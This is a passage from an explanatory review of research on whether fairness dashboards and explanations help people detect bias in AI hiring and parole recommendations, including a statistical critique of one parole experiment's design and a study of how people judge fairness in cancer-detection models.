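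Most participants understood the dashboard poorly. The median test score was 39.6 per cent before they used it and 43.2 per cent afterwards. Those who already knew something about fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard much better, but scored only slightly higher on the test, if at all. However, 72 per cent of the marks involved the overall score, which is unique to this tool, so the test is weaker evidence of whether people can understand a simple comparison such as 26 and 47 per cent.

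The dashboard's main page displayed the groups that fared worst, so people could find the right group without understanding the measures. This is an advantage of group-level figures, since Herbert could see that Black applicants were at the bottom of a list without knowing how to calculate a selection rate.

He would then have to find the cause, and participants got less help with that. When Verheyden and colleagues asked which other attributes might have contributed to a bias, only ten people used the page designed to answer this. Understanding also matters more when people have to choose between measures of fairness. Even specialists can get confused about these measures. Verheyden and colleagues cite the belief that a high impact ratio means a fair system as a misunderstanding, but by their own definition a ratio below 0.8 is the warning sign.

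### The parole experiment

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. Half of the participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of women and men in each half. The profiles came from American court data that record who went on to re-offend. The researchers copied each criminal history across both races and both sexes, so neither race nor sex predicted re-offending.

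Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness explanation. The order of these conditions varied. The explanation was a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased towards one ethnic group overall and how much each input contributed to that bias. It described the system in general and did not explain individual recommendations.

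The researchers simulated the AI. It recommended parole for half the people in every group, regardless of whether they would re-offend, so its advice was right half the time and treated the groups equally. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low bias. Participants therefore read about a biased AI but had no biased recommendations to spot. The researchers measured only how equally the participants themselves treated the groups.

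Daish and colleagues measured each participant's bias as the size of the gap between two groups, regardless of its direction. A participant who was right about 75 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women would have a gap in accuracy of 25 percentage points, and so would one with the opposite results. The gaps shrank when participants had the AI's advice, and shrank further when they had explanations.

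| | Decisions per person | Average gap by sex | Average gap by race | Expected gap with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With AI and explanations | 32 | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The last column gives the gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time, which was roughly participants' accuracy in every condition. Chance alone will usually produce a gap, and a larger one when the person makes fewer decisions. One extra mistake about a woman adds 25 points to the gap if the person decides on four men and four women, but about 6 points with 16 of each. The unequal numbers of decisions would therefore produce nearly the whole pattern even if the explanations had no effect. The observed gaps are slightly smaller than the expected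 ones, perhaps because some cases were easy for almost everybody.

Daish and colleagues considered this problem. They ran a simulation before the experiment and found that the variation introduced by the design was not significant. This finding is hard to reconcile with the gaps expected from elementary probability. Varying the order of the conditions does not help, because each condition kept its own number of decisions.

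The study also reports that participants became better at denying parole to the right people. On average, 45 per cent of a participant's denials were correct when the participant decided alone, 53 per cent with the AI and 63 per cent with explanations. But half of the candidates re-offended, and participants deciding alone judged 60 per cent of all candidates correctly, so more than half of their denials in total must have been correct. The lower average must come from how the researchers averaged across participants, perhaps because those who denied parole to very few candidates had extreme percentages. Such percentages are more common with eight decisions than with 32, so the design may also explain part of this improvement.

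A sample of 48 can be enough to detect a large effect when everyone takes part in every condition, because each person's responses can be compared across conditions. It is too small to show reliably whether, for example, Black and white participants respond differently. But the main problem is the unequal number of decisions in each condition, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of that imbalance. The researchers could test their idea much better by giving participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

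Their other results give little sign that the explanations affected how people used the AI. Participants agreed with it in 58.9 per cent of cases without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, not a significant difference. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent. Daish and colleagues describe this as a high degree of understanding and conclude that participants consciously moderated the AI's bias. But more than a third of the answers were wrong, and the recommendations contained no bias to moderate. Participants also found the version with explanations significantly harder to use.

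### When people disagree about what is unfair

A person can read the figures for two groups correctly and still not regard the difference as unfair. The groups may have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group. If Herbert learns that the system invites 26 per cent of Black applicants and 47 per cent of white applicants, his opinion will depend on whether he thinks the groups are equally qualified. They are equally qualified in the toy rule example, but he could not tell this from the selection rates.

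Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how people judge the fairness of systems for detecting cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. They told participants how well a separate model worked for each group instead of giving them the base rates, which are easy to misinterpret. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible joint systems. One was 88 per cent accurate for both groups, another was 83 per cent accurate for both, and the third kept the original difference.

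When the separate models worked equally well, participants rated equal accuracy as fairer. When one model was 10 points better, they gave the highest average ratings to the system that kept the difference. They tended to prefer it even to the system that was 88 per cent accurate for everyone, though the evidence for this preference was weaker. The 88 per cent system would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original difference as a reference point. Participants may also have assumed that cancer was harder to detect in Race B.

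Participants also saw how much training data there was for each group. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a difference more readily when a shortage of data cannot explain it. This is plausible, but their evidence is that preferences were significant in one set of cases and not in another, which does not establish that the two sets differ.

These results come from a narrow sample. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers kept only 85 after checking the quality of the answers. Most of the 85 said they knew a fair amount about machine learning. Still, the study gives reason not to treat opinions as a measure of actual fairness. When a system treats a group worse, people may still call it fair if they believe the group is harder to judge, whether or not that belief is correct.

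### What helped and what only changed opinions

In Goyal and colleagues' study, telling people which colleges were associated with women changed their opinions even without explanations, but it changed their decisions only when they could also see how the model had used the college. Some participants had trouble remembering the associations they had been told about. One participant recognised Bryn Mawr as a women's college before being told, but did not know how to judge from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

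Herbert's software could avoid both problems by showing two facts next to the deduction. In the earlier example, it would show that two thirds of the applicants from P are Black, compared with about 5 per cent of the others, and that April would have scored 62 points without the deduction. Herbert would then know that the address is closely linked to race and what difference it made to April. Some people would still follow the system. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

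Training people about their own biases might also help. HCAMag reports that bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment was 13 per cent lower when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious biases. The test contains no information about the AI, so it may have made participants more careful about race in general. The test might be less useful against a bias that works through a proxy such as an address.

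People who took more time also got better results, both on the recruitment platform and among the users of Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard. But people who choose to take longer may be more conscientious in other ways, so neither result shows that a company could make its managers fairer by slowing them down. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign how much time people take.

Gao, Xu and Liu have proposed an experiment on AI hiring in which participants would get either rich or sparse explanations, and some in each group would first get a warning about bias. The researchers plan to use signal detection theory, which could show whether a warning makes people better at recognising biased recommendations or only more inclined to object.
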